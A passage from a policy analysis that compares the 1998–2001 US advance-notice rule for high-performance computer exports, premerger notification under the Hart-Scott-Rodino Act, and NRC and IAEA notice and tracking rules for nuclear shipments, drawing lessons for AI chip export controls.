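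The figures would not directly show whether there was a logjam. Because silence counted as consent, a backlog would have led to unread notices instead of delayed exports. The share of notices that officials challenged fell by two thirds while the volume doubled. Officials could have been reading less carefully, but it could also be that exporters had stopped proposing sales they expected officials to reject, or that most of the additional notices concerned ordinary machines for ordinary customers. India explains only a little of the change. The United States imposed sanctions after India's nuclear tests in May 1998, and officials challenged 21 of 39 Indian notices in the first period, but without those notices the rate for that period would still have been 9%.

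In the first period, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 59 sales, Defense to 55, State to 14, Commerce to three and Energy to none. Some of these objections overlapped, and Commerce told GAO that agencies often didn't object once another agency had. Even so, Commerce would probably have stopped far fewer sales if it alone had read the notices. The arms control agency was especially worried about Chinese telecommunications companies, which accounted for 29 of its objections. Its officials believed these companies had close ties to the military, whereas an exporter would have seen them as civilian customers.

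In nine of the challenged sales, the buyer had already received computers without a licence under the old rules, which makes these cases particularly useful for comparing the two systems. Four of the sales were to China, four to India and one to Israel. Commerce noted that nine was only 2.61% of the earlier unlicensed exports, while GAO replied that the cases showed the notice process was identifying suspect users. Both points are fair, but only five of the cases suggest that government review caught something exporters had missed, because the four Indian objections rested on sanctions that did not exist when the earlier computers were sold.

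The 1998 change also affected who judged the customers, as well as the timing. Companies had previously judged their own, but now several agencies did so with information that companies didn't have. If the same agencies had studied complete quarterly reports with the same care, they might have picked out many of the same buyers, but only after the computers had been delivered.

### What "returned" means

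Commerce denied 12 licences in the whole period, about one for every 314 notices. The claim that the procedure stopped 165 sales therefore depends mostly on the 153 applications that Commerce returned.

GAO considered that returning an application in effect blocked the export, since the agencies had already decided that it needed a licence. This is correct for that particular sale. But Commerce returned some applications because the exporter failed to supply further information within 30 days, and others because the buyer cancelled the order or changed the specification or the intended use. In some cases the exporter withdrew the application and sold the customer a computer below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence. A buyer who was working on missiles would then still have obtained a slower computer, or perhaps several.

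An exporter could also reapply, but Commerce had no system for tracking this and relied on its licensing officers' memories. One officer told GAO that very few of the returned applications were resubmitted. The number of dangerous sales that the notices prevented is therefore somewhere between a handful and about 165, and the records don't allow a better estimate. Westin said in 2001 that nobody could judge the significance of the unapproved applications without a proper study of how much the computers would have helped the countries buying them.

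Some of the denials do look important. In *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (1999), a House Armed Services Committee hearing record, Milhollin described two Digital Equipment sales that Commerce had refused. One was a $250,000 computer for the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, whose reactors produced plutonium that India could use in bombs. The other was a $348,000 computer for the Harbin Institute of Technology, which he said made parts for Chinese long-range missiles. These sums were tiny for the companies involved, and he argued that the companies should be grateful to have avoided the embarrassment of such sales.

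Officials could also change the terms of a sale. All 16 licences that Commerce approved in the first period barred resale or re-export without permission, required the user to follow a security plan, and required the exporter to verify delivery and installation. Without the notice, those 16 computers would have shipped under the general rules for unlicensed sales.

### What the inspections caught

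The same act required Commerce to inspect every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sold to a third-tier country, with or without a licence. In the first year, companies exported 390 of them. Commerce completed inspections of 104, or 27%.

| | Exported | Inspected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| All other countries | 55 | 20 | 36% |

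China was the main obstacle. It did not allow American inspections until June 1998, and it refused to apply the new arrangement to the 105 computers that had arrived earlier. Another 82 arrived later but could not be inspected because they had been shipped without the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement required. American exporters did not have to obtain one until February 1999. The backlog persisted, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) put the number of outstanding checks in China at more than 700.

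Over roughly the same period, officials reviewed 503 notices of sales to China, more than for any other country. Advance notice worked best in China, where inspections barely worked, because a notice needs cooperation only from the American seller, who wants to ship and has something to lose. An inspection also needs cooperation from the host government.

Inspectors typically toured a country or region in pairs for two or three weeks, checking serial numbers and asking who had remote access. All 104 completed inspections were favourable. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was in the right building, but officials from the US nuclear laboratories told GAO that it would be easy to hide what the computer was used for.

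One unfinished check, however, found that a distributor appeared to have sold two computers to a military user. As with today's AI chip notices, officials could screen only the user the seller named. In China, the inspections were a poor substitute for the notices, but they were still needed for computers that passed to another user after delivery.

Commerce complained that the inspections took staff away from investigations, but when GAO asked, it could not identify any other check it had missed as a result.

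### The cost to sellers

The paperwork was light. By Commerce's own estimates, exporters would have spent about 4,200 hours over 32 months on 3,764 notices and the same number of follow-up reports. That is less work than one full-time job across the whole industry.

Companies objected more to having to know the final user in advance. Dan Hoydysh of the computer maker Unisys, speaking for an industry coalition, told the House Armed Services Committee in October 1999 that many manufacturers sold through chains of distributors. These manufacturers could not name the final customer at the time of export, so they could not file a valid notice. He said companies had lost sales, pulled back from some markets, or removed features to get their products under the threshold, and that Apple was forgoing tens of thousands of sales in a single quarter.

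These figures come from an industry coalition that wanted the threshold raised. If they are even roughly right, the 3,764 notices leave out most of the burden on exporters, because companies filed no notice for the sales they gave up. However, Congress was worried about just those distributors who couldn't say where a computer would end up.

### How the threshold overtook the rule

In 1997 Reinsch predicted that the absurdity of the law "will become obvious within a short period of time". He was right about the 2,000-MTOPS threshold. In *Testimony of William A. Reinsch* (1998), he reported that manufacturers were making millions of 500-MTOPS chips. By September 1999, Apple was selling a personal computer rated at about 2,700 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson, in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), put most new desktop computers in 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000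 MTOPS. If Congress had frozen the threshold, a company sending an office computer to Cairo would have had to wait ten days for clearance from Washington.

The president could raise the notice threshold, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days. Hoydysh complained that this was longer than the life cycle of many products. The licence threshold could rise immediately, so the two moved at different times:

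| Date | Notice required above | Licence required above (civilian buyers) |
|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS | 7,000 MTOPS |
| January 2000 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| December 2000 | 12,500 | 28,000 |
| 20 March 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |

The last change ended the notice requirement in practice. A notice was useful only for computers powerful enough to need one but not a licence, and once the thresholds were equal, there were no such computers. Anything above 85,000 MTOPS needed a licence, and anything below it could go to a civilian buyer in China or Russia with no routine review beforehand.

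Westin told the Senate that this was a loss because the lower notice threshold had worked as a "tripwire", allowing the government to block or delay some exports and attach conditions to others. She was also concerned about a proposal to drop the annual report to Congress on computer exports, since the report could help officials detect patterns in who was buying. The administration had proposed repealing the notice law, but Congress did not agree, and as late as May 2003 the House rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207.

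### The clustering objection

The administration objected to the inconvenience to exporters, but its stronger argument was that buyers could link many weaker computers into a cluster and get the performance of a controlled machine without needing permission. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) accepted this. It found that people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, above the licence threshold, which was then 28,000. A research centre in India already had such a cluster. GAO concluded that controls on individual computers were ineffective at keeping high-performance computing from countries of concern.

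If so, the notices may have stopped sales without stopping much weapons work. The Harbin Institute could not buy its $348,000 computer from Digital Equipment, but it might have bought a few dozen smaller ones instead. In an earlier version of the objection, Reinsch noted that a buyer could order a system below 2,000 MTOPS and add processor boards later to reach 5,000 or 6,000. GAO asked agencies for evidence that countries of concern had done this in violation of the rules, but they provided none.

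Experts at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO, however, that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move the data around by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer, although the State Department continued to argue that clustering had made control impossible. The loss in performance depended on the problem, since some calculations are harder to divide among many machines.

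Clustering therefore weakened the case for the notices but didn't eliminate it. A weapons laboratory forced to build and run its own cluster would need time and skilled staff to do so, while the notice delayed an honest seller by ten days. But this benefit shrank each year as clusters improved, and nobody in government had measured it.

In January 2002 the administration raised the licence threshold again, to 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousand times the 1993 level. It said that ten companies would soon be selling computers that powerful, but when GAO contacted them that spring, only one was doing so. Officials now saw few of the sales they had once reviewed. Under the notice rule they had looked at about 35 sales a week, but in all of 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and it approved all but one.

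## What does premerger notification show about waiting periods?

In February 2001, a month before the computer notices effectively ended, the United States also stopped requiring advance notice of many company mergers. Economists have studied the merger change much more closely than the end of the computer notices. Antitrust officials kept all their legal powers over the newly exempt deals, but they investigated them about a tenth as often, and competitors bought each other more than they otherwise would have. Companies planning larger mergers must still give notice and wait before they combine. Only some of these lessons apply to chip sales, which are much harder to see and to undo than mergers.

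### Before 1976

The Clayton Act of 1914 bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition, but for decades companies could merge without telling the government first. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which enforce the ban, learned of many deals from newspapers. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, the economist Thomas Wollmann quotes Senator Philip Hart's 1975 complaint that the agencies might well miss any merger the Wall Street Journal missed.

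Companies with a doubtful deal therefore had good reason to close it quickly and quietly, then drag out any lawsuit. These deals were called "midnight mergers". Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, gives the example of El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential rival in one market. The government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, even when an agency could prove that a merger was illegal, courts often refused to break up the combined company, and the harm to customers continued.

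Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which requires companies to notify the government and wait before completing large mergers. At the time, the evidence for the law came mostly from a few notorious cases and from enforcers who wanted the power. But lawsuits over completed mergers are still slow. Facebook, now Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In August 2026, Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reported that business groups were urging an appeals court not to revive the FTC's case over the two purchases.

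### How the wait works

The Act applies to deals above a size threshold, which rises with the economy and is about $134 million in 2026. Many larger deals are exempt. FTC analysis suggests that 15–20% of American deals are reportable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026).

In most cases both buyer and seller file a form, which goes to both agencies and generally stays confidential. Suppose they file on 1 March. The usual waiting period is 30 days, though it is 15 for bankruptcy sales and for cash offers made directly to shareholders. The companies may not combine before it ends, and it can end in several ways:

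- If the companies ask for early termination and the agencies see no problem, the wait might end in mid-March.
- If the agencies do nothing, it expires on 31 March and the companies may close the deal.
- If one agency wants to know more, it issues a "second request" for documents and data. The wait then continues until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. If they finish on 1 September, it expires on 1 October.

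The FTC estimates that a second request costs an average of $4.3 million and adds 7.9 months, according to Mondaq's *Merger Filing Update*.

Silence therefore counts as permission, as it did under the computer rule. But merger officials, unlike those who reviewed computer sales, can extend the wait by issuing a second request. This lets them keep the standard wait fairly short and spend months on the few deals that worry them.

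However, the FTC and the Justice Department have less power at the end of a review than the agencies that reviewed computer sales. Those agencies could trigger a licence requirement by objecting, whereas the FTC or the Justice Department must persuade a court to block a merger. In 2025 the FTC sued to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. The court ruled against the FTC, but the lawsuit had prompted the companies to sell part of a competing coatings business.

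Companies that ignore the wait face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 a day. A company that closed a deal without filing and was caught a year later could owe about $19.4 million. The penalty also applies to companies that sign a deal and start running the business together before the wait ends, which lawyers call gun jumping. Two oil companies, XCL and Verdun, took over much of the daily running of another, EP Energy, before their $1.4 billion deal closed. The three agreed to pay $5.6 million, or 0.4% of the deal's value.

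### Two deals in a hundred

Companies reported 2,006 deals in the year to September 2025. The agencies could have issued a second request in 1,944 of them, and the FTC bases its percentages on that number.

| Stage | Deals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported and open to a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| One agency began an initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second request | 41 | 2.1% |
| Enforcement action against a reported deal | 16 | 0.8% |

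The 16 enforcement actions include some against deals reported the year before, so the last percentage is approximate. The agencies also acted against two deals that companies had not reported under the Act. The agencies took five of the 18 to court and settled five others. Companies restructured another four after officials raised concerns, and abandoned the remaining four before a lawsuit began.

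At least half of the interventions therefore changed a deal instead of stopping it. Synopsys and Ansys, which make software for designing chips, completed a $35 billion merger after agreeing to sell off some of their products to another company. Officials used the computer notices similarly when they attached conditions to sales.

Officials challenged 5.4% of the computer notices, more than twice the share of mergers that now draw a second request. Neither figure shows whether officials picked the right cases, but the merger agencies do concentrate on the biggest deals. They issued second requests in four of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion, and in none of the 195 worth between $200 million and $300 million.

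If reportable deals make up 15–20% of the total, companies also completed roughly 8,000 to 11,000 unreported deals that year. The agencies acted against two of them. These figures may overstate the case for notice, because the unreported deals are mostly small and might be less harmful.

The agencies' policy partly determines how long harmless deals wait. In fiscal 2016, the agencies granted 1,102 of 1,374 requests for early termination of the waiting period, or 80%. They suspended the practice in February 2021, and in fiscal 2023 they granted none of 780 requests. The law had not changed, but companies that might once have closed a deal after two weeks had to wait the full 30 days. The agencies resumed early termination in February 2025 and granted 265 of 911 requests that fiscal year.

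### A longer form

The resumption was part of a bargain within the FTC over a much longer filing form, which took effect on 10 February 2025. Merging companies had to provide more information about their supply relationships, products in development and the people with influence over the merged company. They also had to report certain acquisitions from the previous five years, so that officials could spot a company buying up many small rivals. The 12-month history that BIS wanted from chip sellers had a similar purpose.

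The FTC estimated that its new premerger notification form would raise average preparation time from 37 hours to 105, according to the National Law Review. The version it first proposed in 2023 would have taken 144 hours. Even the old form takes about 40 times as long to prepare as a computer notice did.

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck the new form down. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the statute lets the FTC require information that is "necessary and appropriate", and the court took this to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs. It put the extra cost at $139.3 million a year, or about $40,000 per filing. The FTC had not identified any illegal merger in the old form's 46 years that the new form would have prevented.

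The lack of examples proves less than the court supposed, because an agency that let an illegal merger through for lack of information might never discover its mistake. The court's point about who bears the cost is stronger. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) made the same argument to the agencies, that about 97 filers bear the cost of a longer form for every three whose deals get a closer look. The court thought the FTC should have considered cheaper alternatives, including voluntary submissions and better-targeted second requests.

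The FTC appealed, but the appeals court refused to keep the new form in force in the meantime. In May 2026 the court paused the appeal at the FTC's request. The pause lasts until 31 December, according to MLex's *Court stays proceedings in US FTC appeal of US Chamber win* (2026). The old form therefore applies again, though companies may use the longer new one. The FTC still wants more information than the old form provides, and Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026) reports that the agency aimed to publish any new proposal by the end of 2026.

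### What happened when small deals no longer needed notice

Until 2001, the Act exempted deals below roughly $10–15 million. Congress then raised the threshold to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this sudden change to measure the effect of notice.

“Stealth Consolidation” splits about 57,000 mergers between 1994 and 2011 into deals that needed notice throughout and deals that the 2001 change exempted. The table gives yearly averages from the paper's 2018 online appendix, leaving out 2001.

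| | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| **Newly exempt deals** | | |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Notices | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations as a share of mergers | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| **Deals that always needed notice** | | |
| Mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Notices | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations | 286 | 250 |
| Investigations as a share of mergers | 18.6% | 19.7% |

The agencies went on investigating about a fifth of the larger deals, so they had not become more lenient in general. They could still investigate and challenge any smaller deal, because Congress had changed only which deals companies had to report. But they now had to find those deals for themselves, and mostly they didn't. (The figure of 12 investigations is partly an estimate, since Wollmann had no FTC count of investigations into unreported deals and doubled the Justice Department's.)

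Wollmann also tested whether companies behaved differently once they no longer had to give notice. He compared mergers between competitors, which antitrust officials worry about most, with other mergers. He did not rely on the total number of mergers because it rises and falls with the economy, and it fell among both newly exempt and larger deals after 2001. He counted two companies as competitors if they had the same four-digit industry code. Among the newly exempt deals, mergers between competitors rose relative to other mergers. He then subtracted the equivalent change among larger deals, in case competitors had become keener to merge for some other reason, leaving about 324 extra mergers between competitors a year.

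The result is fairly robust. Wollmann's estimate was 235 a year when he excluded mergers worth more than $150 million, which are a poor comparison for small ones, and 241 when he excluded software companies. Less paperwork is unlikely to explain the result, since the exemption spared other merging companies the same paperwork. Wollmann concluded that before the exemption, companies had avoided mergers they expected officials to challenge.

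This is good evidence that officials need to be told about deals, but weaker evidence about when they need to be told. After 2001 the exempt companies did not have to file anything, before or after closing. If Congress had instead required a report within 30 days of closing, officials would have known about the same deals and might have investigated many of them. But they would then have faced the same problem as in the El Paso case, where the government knew about the merger and still took 17 years to undo it. The 2001 figures therefore support requiring a filing, but the case for requiring it before closing rests more on less systematic evidence from before 1976.

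### Did the extra mergers do harm?

Stapp accepted that the higher threshold had led to more mergers but objected that Wollmann had not shown them to be harmful. Industry codes are much broader than real markets, so two companies with the same code might never compete. He cited research on 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s. In 52 of them, the four-digit industry was at least 100 times the size of the affected market. Companies might also have held back from harmless mergers for fear of a mistaken challenge, so some of the extra deals may have been a benefit of the change. And the agencies blocked so few mergers, about 13 a year before 2001 and nine afterwards, that the data could not show whether the higher threshold had affected the number.

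Wollmann acknowledged that his results did not settle whether the higher threshold was a good policy. His later work on kidney dialysis answers much of the criticism. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week and go to a clinic nearby, so researchers can identify which clinics actually compete. Between 1996 and 2017 about 4,000 clinics changed hands, roughly half of them in deals that needed notice. In those deals, the FTC required the sale of almost 90% of the clinics whose purchase would have reduced local competition most. It required almost none in the deals that did not need notice, even when the purchase created a local monopoly.

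Patients did worse after the exempt purchases that greatly reduced competition. Survival rates fell by two percentage points from 86%, and hospitalisation rates rose by four points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger in the period would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government an extra $10 million. These totals come from a model and leave out the companies' own filing costs. Those costs would be unlikely to close so large a gap, but small mergers are unusually likely to do harm in the dialysis industry.

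Other research suggests the same. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* finds that share prices do unusually well both for companies that make below-threshold purchases and for their competitors. This is consistent with investors expecting the mergers to let the whole industry raise prices, although it could have other causes. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* links the 2001 change to a shift towards deals within the same industry and by repeat buyers, but the patterns in manufacturing and services are very different.

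Companies also became more secretive. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), Wollmann found that deals with no published price rose by almost 50% relative to other deals by the end of the period he studied. Law firms had been warning clients that a public announcement could alert officials to a merger they might otherwise miss. While notice was compulsory, companies had no reason to hide a deal's terms from antitrust officials, who already had them. Removing the requirement therefore made officials' other sources of information worse too.

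### From companies to chips

If Congress was right that mergers are hard enough to undo to justify a waiting period, the case for one is stronger for chip exports, which are even harder to reverse. A merged company remains under the jurisdiction of American courts. In December 2025, for example, a court approved a settlement in which UnitedHealth and Amedisys agreed to sell at least 164 home-health and hospice locations across 19 states. No American court can make a company in Shenzhen return its servers, and a smuggled chip can be in China within weeks of leaving its last lawful owner.

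Officials also have fewer other ways to learn about chip sales. Even without notices, the merger agencies found about 12 newly exempt deals a year to investigate. They watch the business press, and competitors and customers complain to them. Nobody announces a resale of 50 servers in Johor, for example, and nobody nearby has a reason to complain about it. Officials would therefore probably learn more from an advance filing about chips than they do from one about a merger, though a report filed soon after the sale would give them much of the same information.

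BIS can also act on a notice more easily than the FTC can, because it can require a licence without first persuading a judge. Even a short waiting period could therefore give it time to stop a sale.

The analogy is weakest in comparing the people who file. Merging companies have lawyers and reputations, and a merger is hard to keep secret forever. In fiscal 2025 the agencies received 31 late filings from companies that had failed to give notice, and a penalty that grows every day gives such companies a strong reason to come forward. A shell company set up to buy servers can disappear before anyone can fine it. The companies in Wollmann's study were responding to a legal exemption, so his results don't show that people willing to break the law would respond to notice in the same way.

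Officials may also find it harder to recognise a bad chip sale than a bad merger. A merger's danger usually comes from what the two companies already sell, which officials can check before the deal closes. For example, they can see that a dialysis chain is buying the only other clinic in town. The danger in a chip sale depends on what the buyer does later, and a buyer planning to pass the servers on will name a respectable user and use. A 30-day wait therefore helps only if officials can learn something in that time that isn't in the filing.

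Chips far outnumber mergers, but that may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, because officials review filings and one filing can cover thousands of chips. Exporters filed about 1,400 computer notices a year, fewer than the 2,006 mergers that companies reported in fiscal 2025. A notice rule limited to manufacturers' large first sales might produce a similar workload, and it would cover the sellers who most resemble merging companies. Extending the rule to every resale and relocation would add many more filings from small brokers and foreign owners whom American officials would struggle to locate or fine.

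## What do rules for nuclear and radioactive shipments show about using both timings?

Nuclear regulators avoid much of the trouble with untraceable brokers because they license everyone who may hold dangerous material. They also require both advance notice and a later report. The notice gives police time to guard the shipment, or inspectors time to count and seal it, and the report confirms that it arrived. Few of the notices let officials veto a shipment, because the licence already determines whether it is allowed. The weak point is the licence check, as investigators have shown by repeatedly ordering radioactive material for companies that existed only on paper.

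The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear material in the United States, is rewriting many of these rules under a May 2025 executive order. The deadlines below were in force in mid-2026. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, lists a revised export rule for 27 August 2026 and the final rules on security, radiation protection and radioactive sources for between January and March 2027.

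### Notices before departure

Suppose a company plans to send highly radioactive waste to a disposal site in another state during the week beginning 15 March. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, *§ 71.97 Advance notification of shipment of irradiated reactor fuel* requires the company to write to the NRC, the governor of each state on the route, and any participating Tribe whose reservation the route crosses. A mailed notice must be postmarked by 8 March, and a notice sent any other way must arrive by 11 March.

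The company names the shipper, carrier and receiver, describes the waste, and gives the seven-day periods in which it expects the shipment to leave, cross each border and arrive. It telephones the governor's office if the schedule slips and sends a notice if it cancels the shipment. But the rule contains no procedure for objecting, and the waste may leave even if a governor protests.

Spent fuel, which is used reactor fuel, requires the most elaborate preparations. Section 73.37 of the regulations requires notice to governors for this too. The NRC (2012) described the threshold as more than 100 grams of fuel giving off over 100 rems an hour at three feet, enough to make someone standing there ill after about an hour. The NRC requires shippers to coordinate with police along the entire route, provide armed escorts, monitor the shipment continuously and give the driver a way to immobilise the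 vehicle. The NRC's *Physical Protection of Irradiated Reactor Fuel in Transit* explains that these measures are meant to detect an attack early, alert responding forces, and make it hard to move a stolen shipment into a heavily populated area. A report sent after the shipment would arrive too late for police to help with any of this.

Radioactive sources are much smaller, often sealed capsules that hospitals use to treat cancer and companies use to sterilise instruments or inspect metal. Regulators sort them into five categories by quantity, with category 1 the most dangerous. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 37.77 Advance notification of shipment of category 1 quantities* requires notice to the NRC and governors before a category 1 shipment leaves. In April 2026, the NRC proposed loosening other protections for sources, but its list of changes did not include this notice requirement.

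The eCFR's *§ 110.50 Terms* requires a separate notice for exports and imports of category 1 and 2 material. The NRC must receive an export notice seven days before shipment if practical, and never less than 24 hours before. The exporter must also notify the government of the importing country. An import notice must always reach the NRC seven days before shipment. The NRC used to allow the same flexibility for imports as for exports, but removed it to give its staff time to verify the information.

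By this stage the exporter already has permission. Under its export rule, the NRC (2005) will not license a category 1 export until the importing country's government has consented. Both governments then learn from the notice when to expect the material. If the NRC learned something alarming in those seven days, it would have to use a separate power, such as suspending the licence.

Section 110.50 does contain one notice requirement that lets a foreign government block a shipment. Some nuclear material in the United States carries obligations to another country under a cooperation agreement. Unless the licence specifically covers such material, the exporter must either have the licence amended or give at least 40 days' notice. An exporter that gives notice may not ship until the NRC has confirmed in writing that the foreign government agrees, even if the 40 days have passed. Under the computer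 rule of 1998, by contrast, an exporter could ship if it received no objection within ten days.

### Counting and sealing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it uses advance notice to establish what a shipment contains. Its model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires a country to tell the agency about any export of more than one "effective kilogram", normally at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping. This unit adjusts weight for strategic importance, so one effective kilogram equals one kilogram of plutonium but about 625 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4%, a typical level for reactor fuel. Smaller shipments to the same country count together if they pass the threshold within three months, so an exporter cannot avoid giving notice by splitting an order.

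Inspectors can use the two weeks to verify the material and seal the containers. The agreement expressly forbids the agency to delay the transfer, however, so the advance notice gives it a waiting period of sorts but no power to object.

American exporters subject to these agreements send their notices to the NRC under the eCFR's *§ 75.43 Circumstances requiring advance notification*. They must state when and where they will pack the material, where inspectors could verify its quantity and composition, and roughly how many items there will be. If possible, they must also describe any container features that would allow sealing. If the packing or shipment is late, they must telephone the NRC as soon as possible.

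A count is most useful before dispatch, when it can serve as a baseline for later checks. If inspectors first see the material at its destination and some is missing, the sender, the carrier or the receiver could be at fault. If they counted and sealed it before dispatch, a shortage with the seal intact would suggest that the receiver was at fault, while a broken seal would suggest that something happened on the way.

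### Reports from both ends

For spent fuel and the nuclear material most useful in weapons, the NRC requires both advance notice and after-the-fact reporting. The shipper telephones the NRC at least two days before departure, again two hours before departure, and once more when the shipment reaches its destination. It also calls if the schedule changes by more than six hours. Because of the first two calls, officials know when to expect the third. If a shipment is due on Thursday and nobody has called by Friday, they will notice. With only after-the-fact reports, they could not tell a missing report from a week without shipments.

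The National Source Tracking System is a register of category 1 and 2 radioactive sources. The NRC rule that created it also required manufacturers to give every tracked source a unique serial number. Reporting was to begin in November 2007, but the NRC (2007) postponed it to 31 January 2009.

The eCFR's *§ 20.2207 Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources* makes both sides of a transfer file. Suppose a manufacturer ships a source to a hospital on Monday and expects it to arrive on Wednesday:

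1. The manufacturer reports by the close of business on Tuesday. It gives the serial number, the hospital's address and licence number, the shipping date and the estimated arrival date.
2. The hospital receives the source on Wednesday and reports by the close of business on Thursday, giving the same serial number and the date of receipt.
3. If there is no report from the hospital by Friday, officials can see that the source left and has not arrived. The hospital may only have forgotten its paperwork, and a telephone call could settle that.

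The first report is legally after the fact because the source has already left. But it can reach the NRC while the source is still in transit, which gives officials some of the benefit of advance notice without making the seller wait.

The sender and receiver of a category 2 shipment must also agree on a latest arrival time. The receiver must alert the sender if the shipment misses that time, according to the end of the neighbouring section on planning, which is reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 37.77 Advance notification of shipment of category 1 quantities* (2021). The sender may therefore know about a problem before the register shows one.

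Licence holders must correct a wrong or missing report within five business days of discovering it. Every January they compare the sources they hold with the register, and must confirm by the end of the month that the register is right. This yearly check catches mistakes that the daily reports missed, but it relies on licence holders to count honestly.

CNAS's draft for AI chips, by contrast, would require a report only from the previous owner, up to two months after the transfer, so BIS would have no second report to check it against. If the buyer also had to confirm receipt, a shipment that never reached the buyer could show up as a serial number with no matching confirmation. This would require one more filing, from a company that may be foreign.

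The table sets out the main rules.

| What is moving | Who hears about it | When | Can they stop it under this rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly radioactive waste going to disposal | Governors, participating Tribes, NRC | 7 days (post) or 4 days (other means) before the week of departure | No |
| Export of category 1 or 2 material | NRC, importing government | 7 days before if practical, never under 24 hours | No; the licence came first |
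| Import of category 1 or 2 material | NRC | 7 days before | No |
| Export of material with foreign obligations that the licence does not cover | NRC | 40 days before, unless the exporter has the licence amended | Yes |
| Export of more than one effective kilogram | IAEA | Normally two weeks before packing | No; it may verify and seal |
| Spent fuel or weapons-usable material | NRC | 2 days before, 2 hours before, and on arrival | No |
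| Transfer of a category 1 or 2 source | National Source Tracking System, from both sides | By the end of the next business day | No |

Matching reports exposes a missing source only if the two sides' reports disagree or one side fails to file. If a hospital technician stole a source a month after delivery, the two reports would still match. Detecting that theft would require someone to check the source itself.

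The NRC currently requires weekly checks that category 2 material is still present. In *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), the NRC proposes to end these checks, though holders would still have to monitor for unauthorised removal. It says the checks were meant to shorten the time in which theft by an insider could go unnoticed, but argues that staff use many of these sources daily and would soon notice if one were missing. That argument is reasonable for a busy radiography company but weaker for a source in a storeroom, where the next required check that it is there could be the January count.

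### Fake companies and forged licences

GAO has tested these controls four times, its staff said in an agency interview. In 2006, its investigators used a fraudulent licence to bring radioactive material through American border crossings.

In 2007 GAO investigators created a bogus company and obtained a genuine NRC licence for it. The licence allowed the company to buy up to five gauges of a kind that builders use to measure moisture and density, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting*. Each gauge poses little danger on its own. But the investigators altered the licence to remove the limit, and two suppliers quoted prices and agreed to ship the machines, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security*. Together the machines held enough material to reach category 3. The investigators failed once, when they were stopped by Maryland, which ran its own licensing (PBS,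 2007).

The NRC responded by requiring a visit to the company or a face-to-face meeting before it issued such licences. GAO tried again with three fictitious companies and leased empty premises for each. Its 2016 report, also called *Nuclear Security*, found that the controls worked in two cases. In the third, investigators got a genuine licence and used it to order a category 3 quantity, then altered the licence to get a commitment from another seller. Together, the orders added up to a category 2 quantity.

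Starting in 2020, GAO set up five shell companies with websites for its most recent test, according to the NRC. This time the investigators forged licences outright. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes how they bought a category 3 quantity from two sellers, paid the invoices and refused the packages so that the material went back safely. Physics Today's *Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials* explains that a category 3 quantity is less than ten times the amount that can cause permanent injury. GAO estimates that dispersing that much with explosives could cost billions of dollars.

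The attempts show that a seller may accept a convincing document without checking with the authority that supposedly issued it, but there were too few to show how often a real criminal would succeed.

These sales show less about after-the-fact reports, because the tracking system does not cover category 3 and the sellers had nothing to report. If the system had covered them, the outcome would have depended on what officials did with the reports. Each seller would have entered the buyer's licence number by the end of the next business day. A quick comparison with the list of real licences would have exposed a forged number, though the package might have arrived by then. In 2007 the number was genuine, so officials would also have needed to compare the quantity ordered with the quantity allowed.

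A check before the sale would have caught all the doctored licences, and it needn't involve a waiting period. Sellers of larger quantities already confirm the buyer's licence with the authority that issued it or through an online system. GAO wanted the NRC to immediately require the same check for category 3 quantities. The check would take the seller a few minutes in most cases. In the 2016 test, it could have stopped the second order but not the first, which investigators placed before altering the licence.

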